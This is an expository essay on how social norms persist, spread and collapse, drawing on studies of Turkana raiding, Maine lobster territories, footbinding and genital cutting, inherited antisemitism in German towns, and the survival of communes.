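Handley and Mathew's main argument for selection concerns norms about raiding. In one Turkana area, raids account for half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups while deterring raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana, and warriors beat and fine men of their own age who behave as cowards. Handley and Mathew argue that people who chose norms simply for their benefits would have extended the ban on raiding to their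 neighbours, so something else must have limited it to fellow Turkana. But peace between ethnic groups is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each side may gain by raiding a neighbour that has stopped raiding, and the two sides share no elders or age-mates who could punish the raiders. Peace could therefore fail without any history of selection.

The study also recorded opinions about imaginary cases at one moment, and opinions can differ from conduct. Parents among the Mukogodo, another Kenyan people, say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* suggests they probably took the stated norm from higher-status neighbours.

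### Lobster territories in Maine

Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, trace changes in Maine lobster fishing over more than a century. A lobster fisher there needs a state licence and, in practice, acceptance by a "harbor gang", a group of up to about fifty boats that claims a stretch of sea and destroys intruders' traps. Cutting traps is illegal and invites retaliation, so the members who do it take a personal risk for a benefit the whole gang shares.

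Waring and Acheson used a checklist to look for differences between gangs and evidence that practices had spread from one gang to another. They also looked for signs that a practice is an adaptation of the group, such as members making sacrifices for one another, dividing up tasks and restricting who may join.

Most mainland gangs defend the water near their harbour strongly and the outer parts weakly, while island gangs defend a sharp boundary all the way round. Stronger gangs can gain at others' expense. Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, and after years of trap-cutting they had turned the area into shared ground. Waring and Acheson count this as natural selection on groups, though the defending gangs didn't disappear.

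Their strongest example of a useful rule is the trap limit. A lobster fisher catches more by setting more traps, but when everyone does this, each trap catches fewer lobsters, the work increases and more lines get tangled. Seventeen consecutive state legislatures failed to agree on a limit. In the 1970s, four close-knit island gangs imposed their own. One of them, Swan's Island, won an official conservation zone in 1984 with a limit of 475 traps, which lowered costs and raised incomes. Fishers on another island, Isle au Haut, saw how well such zones worked and asked for one in 2002, but did not get it.

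Isle au Haut is a rare documented case of one gang trying to copy another. Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs had copied one another's territorial tactics. They concluded that imitation was the main mechanism after ruling out the others, because fishers seldom move between gangs and the gangs seldom die out or divide. They conceded that they had few well-supported cases of imitation. Ruling out the other mechanisms is weak evidence for imitation because neighbouring gangs faced similar problems and could have found the same solution independently, as Waring and Acheson also note.

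A useful practice can also spread without competition between groups. Some fishers cut holes in their traps to let undersized lobsters out, which saved them from having to throw the lobsters back. They kept the trick secret, but other fishers found out, and in 1978 the state made such vents compulsory with little opposition. In *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions*, Hanes and Waring (2017) found a similar pattern in Maine's blueberry industry. After maggots infested the crop in 1923, canners adopted a new sorting process and an inspection label because any canner who held back would lose sales to competitors. Hanes and Waring regard in-group cooperation and supporting institutions as suggestive but not conclusive evidence of selection on groups.

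### Inheritance or design?

People lobbied, argued and voted for many of Maine's lobster rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups settle on norms largely by accident and competition then weeds out the bad ones. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* makes this objection more generally. In the 1970s, overfishing was ruining the Turkish village of Alanya. After a decade of trial and error, its fishers settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited all of them and let them catch cheats quickly. No rival village had defeated them, and they hadn't copied the system from a more successful one. On this account, people often notice that their group is working badly and redesign its rules for their own advantage. The new rules tend to help the group as well, because each person's fortunes usually depend on the group's.

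The same review points out that habits of cooperation can change within a generation, whereas conflict between groups would need five centuries or more to spread them. Nonliterate groups also make deliberate decisions, as modern fishing towns do. In *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection*, Boehm (1996) used three unusually detailed tribal ethnographies to study how such groups debate what to do in an emergency.

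If people designed the rules, Campbell's argument that old customs hold knowledge their keepers lack is somewhat weaker. The fishers of Alanya knew what their system was for, so anyone who wants to learn from it can ask for their reasons and check whether those reasons apply elsewhere. The system's age adds little beyond showing that it kept working. The fishers' aims also need judging, since people who design rules for their own advantage may do so at the expense of others. In some of Maine's island gangs, for example, only people whose families own land on the island may fish. Older men with high prestige often leave the risky defence of territory to younger members but still get preferential access to the best grounds.

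Boyd, Richerson and their collaborators reply that even when people design rules deliberately, selection can determine which of many designs becomes common. Their definition of cultural group selection includes copying successful groups and moving to them. Users of a groundwater basin in California, for instance, worked out rules for limiting how much they pumped. Surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted these rules, and that borrowing, unlike the original invention, counts as selection between groups.

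They also point to how long customs last. If people could easily redesign their institutions, customs should match present conditions and bear little relation to ancestry. In *Cultural Variation in Africa*, Guglielmino and colleagues (1995) compared 47 traits across 277 African societies. They found that family and kinship customs closely followed language groups, as they would if children had learned them from their elders over many generations. But the study measured the environment by type of vegetation, which could easily miss the conditions that matter to a family. Other practices, including food-sharing, show little trace of shared ancestry.

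The two accounts can both be true, of different norms or of different stages in the history of one norm. But the broad definition makes it harder to learn from survival, because once copying counts as selection, proof of selection no longer shows that any group outlasted another. A norm may have spread because it worked, because the people who held it were admired for something else, or, as the philosopher Nathan Cofnas has argued of norms generally, because the powerful imposed it.

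### Rules that societies share

Researchers can also ask what the societies on record have in common, instead of watching groups compete. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) did this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* to test their theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting what others already possess. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven as morally good.

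The evidence came from ethnographies of 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, a large indexed archive. Coders read passages about ethics and recorded whether people in each society treated each of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, with similar frequency in every region of the world. When a behaviour was missing from a society's record, people there may have been indifferent to it, or the ethnographer may not have asked about it.

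Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used a program to count those words in passages about morality. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Unlike a human reader, however, a word count can't reliably distinguish praise for bravery from mere discussion of it. The evidence of approval therefore still comes mainly from the 60 societies that people coded by hand.

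This is a striking amount of agreement, and the prediction could have failed. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* uses the result from the 60 societies to argue against the claim that punishment and conformity can make any norm stable. If they could, we would expect more societies to condemn generosity or praise disloyalty. The review grants, however, that such societies may have existed and already been replaced.

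### Agreement among survivors

The archive can't show whether that happened. Suppose there were once 100 societies, and 60 lasted long enough for an ethnographer to describe them. All 60 approve of returning favours. If the 40 that failed also approved, the rule doesn't distinguish the survivors from the failures. If 30 of the 40 disapproved, then 60 of the 70 societies with the rule survived and none of the 30 without it did, so the rule looks very important to survival. The archive would hold the same 60 descriptions in both cases.

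The agreement could also have arisen without any society failing. People everywhere raise children, quarrel over property and need help when they are ill, and they may have reached similar rules because they faced similar problems with similar minds. Some of the societies may also have learned their rules from common sources. Curry and colleagues used a sample spread across the world's cultural regions, which reduces Galton's problem, but missionaries, traders and empires had reached many peoples before ethnographers did. In the Kenyan study, the Borana were the most willing of the four peoples to help members of other ethnic groups. Handley and Mathew connect this with the influence of Islam, which has spread the same teaching about giving to many other places.

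Even a rule that every society approves may protect only some people. A Turkana warrior who raids a Samburu camp is being brave and helping his group, which are two of the seven behaviours on the list. He is also taking other people's cattle, but the Turkana norm against raiding doesn't cover Samburu cattle. A Samburu warrior who raids the Turkana could describe his raid the same way. If a survey asked both men whether courage, loyalty and respect for property are good, they would both say yes.

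## Why harmful norms persist and why norms collapse

Punishment can hold almost any norm in place, as the formal models showed, but a harmful norm can also last for centuries when nobody deliberately punishes those who break it. In China, women bound girls' feet for about a thousand years. They started when a girl was six to eight, bending her four smaller toes under the foot, forcing the sole towards the heel and keeping the foot tightly wrapped until it was about four inches long. Binding was extremely painful for the first six to ten years, and by one estimate it killed a tenth of the girls. In 1835, between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area. Less than a century later the practice was disappearing, in most places within a generation.

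In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) set out to explain why footbinding lasted a thousand years and then ended suddenly. He argued that the mechanism that sustained footbinding also sustains female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Its harshest form, infibulation, closes the wound and leaves only a small opening.

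### Nobody can stop alone

In Mackie's account, foot-binding was a convention, like driving on the left. Each family followed it because the others did. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they expected families with sons to reject an unbound bride, and families with sons took binding as a sign that a wife would be faithful. Parents who hated the practice could not spare their daughter without risking her chance of marrying.

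Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, give a simple model of this idea before testing it. Families either cut their daughters and demand cut brides for their sons, or do neither. Pairs of families meet at random, and a marriage follows only if both have the same practice. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a family and cutting a daughter costs it 2, counting her pain and the danger to her health. One family's payoffs are then:

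| | The other family doesn't cut | The other family cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Family doesn't cut | 10 | 0 |
| Family cuts | −2 | 8 |

If everyone cuts, each family gets 8, and a family that stops alone gets 0. If nobody cuts, each gets 10. Both patterns are equilibria, although every family prefers the second. If the value of a marriage is *b* = 10 and the harm from cutting is *c* = 2, a family does better by cutting whenever the share of families who cut is above (b + c)/(2b) = 12/20, or 60%. To escape the first equilibrium, more than 40% of families would have to stop at about the same time.

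Some of the evidence fits this well. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students that Mackie cites, about 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted female genital cutting abolished, yet 66% of the women and half the men planned it for their daughters. The survey's author wrote, "No one dares to be the first to abandon it." In one village in northern Sudan, the local requirement for marriage changed around 1969 from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting. A group of infibulated women remained single while their younger sisters and cousins, who had undergone the milder operation, found husbands.

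But the model also predicts something these cases don't test, which is that within any group of families who marry one another, nearly everyone should cut or nearly nobody should. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the researchers used a physical sign. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting primary school, and doctors doing routine medical checks asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cut.

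One of the 45 communities had an estimated cutting rate of 100%, and the rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating high from low. In many places, families who practiced cutting apparently lived next door to families who didn't.

A community could still contain two separate marriage pools, one for each practice. Efferson and colleagues therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a match because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others said no. An expanded version of the model that allowed for separate pools and for families who didn't mind still predicted cutting rates near zero or one. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect pictures of cut or uncut girls with pleasant and unpleasant words. The scores formed a single cluster, whereas two rival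 norms should have produced two.

Efferson and colleagues concluded that the families they studied are not collectively trapped in the way the simple model describes. They accepted that marriage prospects may matter, since some families in every community said they cared about a match. But some families may cut because they believe their religion requires it or think it makes a girl feminine, and such families would continue even if all their neighbours stopped. The data come from one state in one year, so they don't refute Mackie's account of foot-binding. They do show that an old, harmful and common practice can persist without depending on mutual expectation.

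### False beliefs

Expectations can keep a norm going even when they are wrong. Mackie cites interviews in which educated Sudanese men and women each blamed the other sex for reinfibulation, the practice of closing a woman's wound again after she gives birth. If both were truthful about their own wishes, couples were keeping up a painful practice to satisfy a demand that neither partner made. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, because people have a motive to blame someone else for a practice they are ashamed of.

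People can also be wrong about what the practice does. Mackie describes a "belief trap", a belief that people never check because it seems too dangerous to test. The Bambara of Mali, for example, believed that contact with the clitoris during intercourse would kill a man. Where every girl is cut before puberty, women also can't compare their own bodies with those of uncut women. Infibulated women in Sudan told an interviewer that their urination was normal, and when she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes was normal.

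This is a problem for Campbell's idea that hundreds of generations have tested the customs people inherit. If ten generations never risk breaking a rule, the last knows no more about it than the first did. Competition between groups could still test such a rule, but only if groups without the belief live close enough, and do well enough, for the difference to show.

### A norm that serves the powerful

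Mackie thinks both practices began as a way for rulers and slave-owners to control women. An emperor with thousands of consorts couldn't watch them all, and a woman who could hardly walk was easier to guard. Families just below the court copied the practice to make their daughters acceptable there. Women then married upwards, which left the next rank short of brides. That rank adopted the practice too, and it spread down the ranks until the size of a woman's foot indicated her family's standing.

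The evidence that cutting served slave-owners is more direct than the evidence about foot-binding at the Chinese court. In 1609 a Portuguese friar reported that a people living inland from Mogadishu sewed up girls, especially slaves, who then sold for more because buyers trusted them to be chaste. The story that a tenth-century palace dancer invented foot-binding rests on a source that scholars of China can't otherwise trace, and Mackie says his account of the court's motives is partly conjecture.

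If he is right, the norm outlived the advantage that produced it. An ordinary farmer with one wife gained little from having her crippled, and he lost her labour in the fields. Powerful people couldn't easily end the practice either. China's Manchu conquerors banned foot-binding in 1665, with severe penalties, and failed completely. The payoffs in the table may explain why. When every other family binds, binding yields 8 and stopping yields 0, so even with a penalty of 7 a family is better off breaking the law. Other norms do continue to benefit a particular group. Among lobster fishers in Maine, for example, older men keep the best grounds while younger men defend them.

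### Hatred handed down

A norm or attitude may also survive simply because parents teach it to their children. Evidence for this comes from *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtlaender and Voth 2011), which compares how German towns treated Jews in the fourteenth and twentieth centuries.

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and townspeople across the country murdered their Jewish neighbours. Strasbourg's council was deposed after it tried to protect the city's Jews, and the next council arrested them to be burned. Of 299 towns with a documented Jewish community and a clear record of what happened, 218 had a pogrom and 81 did not.

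Voigtlaender and Voth then looked for physical attacks on Jews in the 1920s, before the Nazis took power. Among towns with data for both periods, attacks occurred in 8.4% of those with a medieval pogrom and 1.5% of the rest. Many of the rest had no known Jewish community in 1348, so a narrower comparison is fairer. Among towns that did have one, 18 of the 215 with a medieval pogrom saw attacks in the 1920s, against 1 of the 79 without. The Nazi party also tended to win more of the 1928 vote in towns with a medieval pogrom. For example, Wertheim and Königheim are about ten kilometres apart and both had medieval Jewish communities, but only Wertheim had a pogrom. In 1928 the Nazi party won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim and 1.6% in Königheim.

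Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by the end of the fifteenth century and did not return in large numbers until the eighteenth. For much of that time, most townspeople would have had no Jewish neighbours to rob, compete with or learn from, so it is hard to see how the hatred could have persisted because it benefited the town.

The study can't show how the hatred survived, because it measures the towns only at the start and end of the period. Parents may have passed it on, or people may have learned it from passion plays that blamed Jews for the death of Christ or from the antisemitic carvings that stayed on church walls. Voigtlaender and Voth found that the link between the two periods vanished in towns of the Hanseatic League, a network of long-distance traders, and weakened in towns that had grown quickly since 1750. Traders lose money by driving outsiders away, and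 fast-growing towns fill up with people whose grandparents lived elsewhere. These results suggest that the hatred lasted where people lost little money by holding it and where few newcomers arrived.

Even among towns that had killed their Jews in the fourteenth century, more than nine in ten had no recorded attack in the 1920s. The contrast between 18 of 215 and 1 of 79 also depends heavily on the one town attacked in the second group. If one more of those 79 towns had been attacked, the ratio of the two rates would have fallen from more than six to about three.

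### Mistaking geography for history

The economist Morgan Kelly has raised a more general objection to studies of this kind, first in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so counting them as separate cases creates a geographical form of Galton's problem. Suppose forty towns in the west of a country had medieval pogroms and forty in the east did not, and the western towns later voted for an extremist party because their main industry had collapsed. A statistician who treats these as eighty separate cases will find a very strong link between the pogroms and the votes. But there are really only two cases, east and west, and the region that had the pogroms could also be the one that voted for the extremist party by chance.

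In a paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) showed that ordinary statistics can find false links in this kind of data. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical" number and a "modern" one. The two numbers were unrelated, but neighbouring towns had similar values for each. A standard test that should report a false link about 5% of the time reported one in 38% of their simulations.

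They then took a leading result from each of 30 well-known studies of persistence and adjusted for broad regional trends and for similarity between neighbouring places. Only two results were still statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Kelly had already reported in *Understanding Persistence* that simpler adjustments for regional trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

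The German pogrom study did better than most. Its result barely changed when Conley and Kelly added simple controls for regional trends. Under their full method, the probability of finding so strong a link by chance, if no real link existed, rose to about 7%. That just misses the conventional 5% standard, but the strength of evidence is much the same. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to refute individual studies, and that a result that misses the standard may still reflect a real effect that the data are too poor to establish.

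In *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause, or try one analysis after another until something looks significant. But he disputes the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real, and that researchers should now study how it works and when it breaks down. He co-wrote one of the disputed studies, so he isn't a neutral judge. However, the original paper also partly answers the critics, because it compared towns with neighbours typically 10 to 25 kilometres away. Differences between eastern and western Germany can't explain a contrast between two towns in the same district. Several pairs in one district may still share a history, so the comparison doesn't remove the whole problem.

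### How a stable norm can end suddenly

Suppose ten households in a village all bind their daughters' feet, and each would stop once a certain number of others had. For the first household that number is zero, so it stops at once. The second will stop once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which will stop only after the other nine. When the first household stops, the second follows, then the third, and soon all ten have stopped.

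If the second household instead waits to see two others stop, only the first household stops, because all the rest are waiting for at least two. Households now wait for an average of 4.6 others instead of 4.5, yet nine go on binding where before none did.

The second village could stay that way for three hundred years. If a new daughter-in-law persuades the second household to follow a single neighbour's example, all ten will stop within a few years. A historian would find centuries of stability followed by a sudden collapse, although binding harmed girls just as much throughout. A good norm can end the same way. If the ten households took turns cleaning a shared well, and each would quit once a certain number of others had, one household's change of mind could leave the whole village with dirty water.

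If the households in the example had waited for 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others to stop first, four would have stopped and six would have carried on indefinitely. Mutual expectation can therefore produce the mixed communities that Efferson and colleagues found in Sudan when families differ enough. Their results count most heavily against the version of the theory in which families are alike, which is also the version behind many campaigns.

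### The end of foot-binding

Nineteenth-century Chinese reformers condemned foot-binding for decades with no apparent effect, and a second Manchu ban failed in 1847. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose Chinese converts pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Reformers outside the churches later took up the pledge, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The new republic banned foot-binding in 1912, and this time the ban worked in many places. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet went from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures presumably describe girls reaching the age for binding, since grown women with bound feet can't all have disappeared in twenty years.)

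Mackie argues that the pledge worked because it covered sons as well as daughters. A family that stopped alone left its daughter without suitors, but families who pledged together provided husbands for one another's daughters. With the payoffs used earlier, members who married among themselves would get 10 each instead of 8. In reality they also had fewer partners to choose from, so joining was worthwhile only once an association reached a certain size. After that, every new member made it more attractive.

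The reformers also told people that the rest of the world didn't bind women's feet, and explained what binding did to the body. This weakened the belief trap and made the norm easier to tip. If the harm that families see in binding rises from 2 to 6, the tipping point moves from 60% to 80%, so just over 20% of families have to stop before the others do better by following, instead of just over 40%. An association that was too small to change the whole marriage market could therefore become large enough without adding members.

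The anthropologist Hill Gates offered a rival explanation. The women she surveyed almost never remembered hearing any campaign against foot-binding, so she doubted that the societies had much effect outside the cities and the elite. She found that binding was more common where girls could work sitting down, for example by making cloth at home. In her account, binding declined when cheap factory goods made that work less valuable.

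Mackie replied that the two explanations are compatible, and that the campaigns could have reached villages indirectly, through the example of higher-ranking families. He also pointed out that foot-binding ended more abruptly and more permanently than other customs affecting women. For example, parents were still arranging more than half of urban marriages in the early twentieth century, and arranged marriage then declined gradually over several decades. Gates, too, found that binding ended quickly wherever it ended. A fall in the value of girls' sedentary work could have pushed families towards the tipping point, and mutual expectation could then explain why binding ended so quickly. But a fast enough collapse in the cloth trade could explain the speed by itself.

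Events in Senegal gave Mackie's theory some support. He later reported that villagers there had devised a pledge against genital cutting without knowing of the theory, and that nearby villages had followed with their own pledges. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers on the Sudanese study, cautioned in a University of Zurich news release that where families differ widely, a public declaration may gather those already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest. Counting pledges can't distinguish this from a real change of norm. Researchers would have to return later and check whether the families who didn't sign have also stopped.

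### Telling lock-in from benefit

The survival of foot-binding for a thousand years is therefore poor evidence that it was good for anyone. We know it was bad because it caused gangrene, killed children and left women barely able to walk, not because it collapsed within a generation. A norm's durability measures only how hard it is to abandon, whether because it helps people or because the first to abandon it would suffer for doing so.

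Some data can help separate these. Researchers can ask people what they would do alone and what they would choose if everyone changed together, as the Somali survey in effect did. If most people would continue a practice on their own but end it if everyone changed together, they are trapped, at least by their own judgment. But people in a belief trap will misjudge the practice's benefits, so their answers can't show whether it helps them.

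In Somalia, where a family lived predicted the type of genital cutting better than where the mother was born. Egyptian Copts who settled in Sudanese cities adopted infibulation, their new neighbours' custom. People who change a practice this readily when they move seem to be responding to what those around them expect rather than to a conviction they grew up with. Stable but opposite rules in similar places also suggest lock-in, because a rule that persisted only because it was useful should be useful in both places.

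The most direct method is to track people's health, income and safety after their group drops a norm for some outside reason, and to compare the results with those from similar groups that kept it. The timing matters. In the payoff table, a family that gives up cutting before anyone else falls from 8 to 0, and it reaches 10 only when the others have stopped too. A researcher who measured only the first families to stop would conclude that the norm had been protecting them.

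## Which communes and shared-resource institutions last

The records of communes come closer than those of most groups to what a study of survival needs, because historians can count the failures along with the survivors. Americans founded hundreds of communes in the nineteenth century, often with a known starting date and strict rules, and many broke up within a few years.

In 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of these communes. According to the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson (2015), the religious communes lasted 25.3 years on average and the secular ones 6.4. Communes that followed the social theorists Robert Owen and Charles Fourier were the shortest-lived, averaging 2.1 and 3.2 years respectively.

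*Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (Sosis and Alcorta, 2003) describes religious communes as about four times more likely than secular ones to survive each year. The figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of failing. Suppose a secular commune had an 85% chance of surviving a year, which is odds of 5.7. A religious commune's odds would then be about 22, or a 96% chance. Over ten years, the difference would compound to a 20% chance of survival for the secular commune and 64% for the religious one.

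Real communes came close to this. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites an earlier count of 143 communes, in which 17% of the secular ones and 63% of the religious ones lasted at least ten years. The two samples cover much the same period and probably share many communes, so they aren't independent evidence.

Religious and secular communes also differed in ways other than religion. Many of the famous long-lived religious communes, such as the Amana Colonies in Iowa, began with European migrants who shared a language and had few ties to their new neighbours. Arriving together in a foreign country could explain some of the longevity that seems to come from faith.

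### Counting sacrifices

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tried to find out how religion helped communes last. They searched 37 histories for the rules of 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted how many of 22 kinds of demanding requirement each commune imposed. These included bans on coffee, alcohol, tobacco and meat, rules about clothing and hair, fasting, celibacy, limits on contact with outsiders, sessions of mutual criticism, and handing over one's belongings on joining. The coders worked blind, so their expectations should not have affected the count.

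Religious communes imposed an average of seven of these requirements, compared with three for secular communes. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements had no detectable relationship with how long secular communes lasted.

Giving up coffee adds as much to the count as giving up sex. The count may also partly reflect reverse causation, since a commune that lasted eighty years had more time to adopt rules than one that lasted three, and probably left more documents recording them. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson made a related complaint about an earlier study by the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who classed a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any point in its history.

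If longer-lived communes had more rules only because they had more time to add them, the longer-lived secular communes should have had more rules too. They didn't, but secular communes demanded so little of their members and ended so soon that a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

### How a sacrifice could help

Sosis and Bressler were testing costly signalling, a theory that began in biology. A gazelle that notices a predator may leap high into the air instead of running at once. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that the leap shows the predator that the gazelle is fit enough to escape, and that the predator can rely on this signal because a weak gazelle couldn't manage the leap.

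A commune has to distinguish people who will work from people who will live off the others' work, and anyone can promise to work. Costly requirements can separate the two if they weigh more heavily on free riders. Sosis argues that they do, because someone who believes that prayer and fasting lead to heaven sees them as worth the trouble, while a free rider sees only lost time and an empty stomach. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

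| | Believer | Free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Value of living in the commune | 10 | 12 |
| Cost of the requirements, as the person sees it | 4 | 13 |
| Net gain from joining | 6 | −1 |

The requirements keep away the free rider, who would otherwise gain 12 by joining and have more reason to join than the believer. The believers can then trust one another, and the commune saves the expense of supervision. Sosis and Alcorta expect such requirements to be most common where people can easily move to another group, because shunning does little to deter someone who can leave.

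The table also suggests why the same demands might not help a secular commune. A devoted socialist may see no more point in giving up coffee than a free rider does. If the requirements lower his net benefit by 13 as well, it falls to −3 and he stays away too.

Sosis and Alcorta also argue that religious rituals rest on claims nobody can check, so disappointment can't easily refute them. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge similarly argued that members of a secular commune expect a better life on earth and leave when they don't get one, while members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death. If this is right, religious communes last longer partly because no one can show that their promises were broken. This would help a commune last whether its promises were true or false, so its survival is not evidence that its teaching is correct.

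Henrich, an anthropologist, argues that people more readily adopt a belief from someone who makes sacrifices for it, so a ritual can create commitment in onlookers as well as reveal it in participants. Children who grow up watching their parents keep fasts may become believers without being screened for commitment.

*Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018), a comparison of 11 groups, casts doubt on the idea that secular ordeals create loyalty too. Everyday experience suggests that they do, and Sosis and Alcorta mention army training camps and the week of humiliations that American student fraternities impose on new members. But the study's four fraternities demanded more of their members than the social clubs did, and their members didn't trust one another significantly more. Differences in these demands also didn't explain which fraternities had more trust. With only four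 fraternities, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large, though its result agrees with the one from the secular communes.

### American communes in the 1990s

Bader and colleagues doubted the whole pattern because most earlier researchers had compared religious and secular communes without adjusting for other differences. They started from a 1995 directory of intentional communities, which include communes, ecovillages and shared houses. They then used a later directory, newsletters, telephone searches and a postal survey to find out which communities still existed in 2000. Of the 454 whose fate they could establish, 85 had disbanded.

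Religious communes again did better, with 86% surviving against 78% of the others. But once Bader and colleagues adjusted for eight other characteristics, religion no longer had a significant effect. Three other characteristics did:

- Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving.
- Each additional year of age raised the odds by about 8%.
- Larger communes had better odds, with a doubling of the population raising them by nearly 40%. (The paper reports a 60% gain for every 1% of growth, which misreads the coefficient.)

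None of these is a moral quality. Red Mountain, a commune in California, folded four years after its founding because someone sold the land it stood on, and its members' honesty had no bearing on the sale. Owning land may also just be a sign of wealth.

Bader and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had almost always got the wrong answer about religion, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Before the adjustment, the odds of survival were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes as for others. Afterwards the estimate was still about 1.5, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Missing information had cut the sample for this analysis to 233 communes. If those failed at the same rate as the full sample, only about 44 of them disbanded, which is very few for separating the effects of nine characteristics.

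Adjusting for age may also have hidden part of religion's effect. The religious communes in the sample were about three and a half years older on average than the secular ones. If religion had helped them survive until 1995, their greater age would be one result of that help, and comparing them only with secular communes of the same age would miss that part of the effect.

The length of the study matters too. Most nineteenth-century comparisons covered a commune's whole life, including the dangerous first years. The modern study covered only five years and began with communes already old enough to be listed in a directory. Over those five years, 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the secular ones survived, rates that don't look very different. If the same rates continued for twenty-five years, 47% of the religious communes and 28% of the secular ones would remain.

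"Religious" also covers different kinds of group in the two periods. Traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant group that holds property in common, are among the strictest and longest-lived religious communities, but they are largely missing from the directory. It does include New Age communes and others that require little of their members. The modern study had no direct measure of strict doctrine or daily ritual. It did measure joining fees and shared income, which also impose costs on members, and neither made a significant difference. So the result doesn't contradict Sosis and Bressler, who found that religion helped most where it was demanding.

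Finally, Bader and colleagues left out 96 communes they couldn't trace, and thought many of these had probably failed. If all of them had, the overall failure rate would have been 33% instead of 19%. Nobody knows whether the missing communes were more often religious or secular, and a large imbalance could change the comparison between the two groups in either direction.

### Prayer and cooperation on the kibbutz

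Survival records don't show whether members of strict religious communities cooperate more. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, tested this on Israeli kibbutzim, where members traditionally share their income equally and have free use of food, electricity and cars. Sixteen kibbutzim belong to a federation of Modern Orthodox Jews, and most of the others are firmly secular. The researchers matched seven religious kibbutzim with secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of collective ownership. The study included 558 participants on 18 kibbutzim.

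Each participant played one game with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. An imaginary envelope held 100 shekels, then worth about 25 dollars, and both players decided how much to take without knowing the other's choice. If they asked for more than 100 in total, both got nothing. Otherwise the money left in the envelope grew by half, and they divided it equally. For example, if one took 20 and the other 60, the remaining 20 would become 30, and they would receive 35 and 75 in total. If both took nothing, each would get 75. But a player whose partner takes nothing does best by taking all 100, so taking little is a form of cooperation.

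| | Average taken (shekels) |
|---|---|
| Religious men | 29.9 |
| Religious women | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 30.5 |

On these averages, religious men were no more cooperative than secular men. Ruffle and Sosis nevertheless concluded that these men were the most cooperative group, because a statistical model put them about 12 shekels below secular men and 9 below secular women. The model adjusted for the share of their lives that religious members had spent on the kibbutz, and for secular members' communal meals and outside jobs. The 12-shekel gap therefore seems to compare a religious man who has just arrived with a secular man who works on the kibbutz and never eats in its dining hall, and few actual pairs of members would fit that description.

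The comparison among religious men is more persuasive. Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray in a group three times a day. Men who went to synagogue daily took 27.2 shekels on average, while those who went less often took 33.1, about the same as the women. Women's attendance made no difference. Sosis and Ruffle (2004), reporting on this research in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, again found the highest cooperation among men who prayed communally every day.

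Prayer may have made these men more cooperative, or men already devoted to the community may have been more willing to get up for morning prayers. Costly signalling requires only the second explanation, because a signal can identify cooperative people without making them cooperative. But a kibbutz that introduced mandatory daily prayer to become more cooperative would need prayer itself to increase cooperation.

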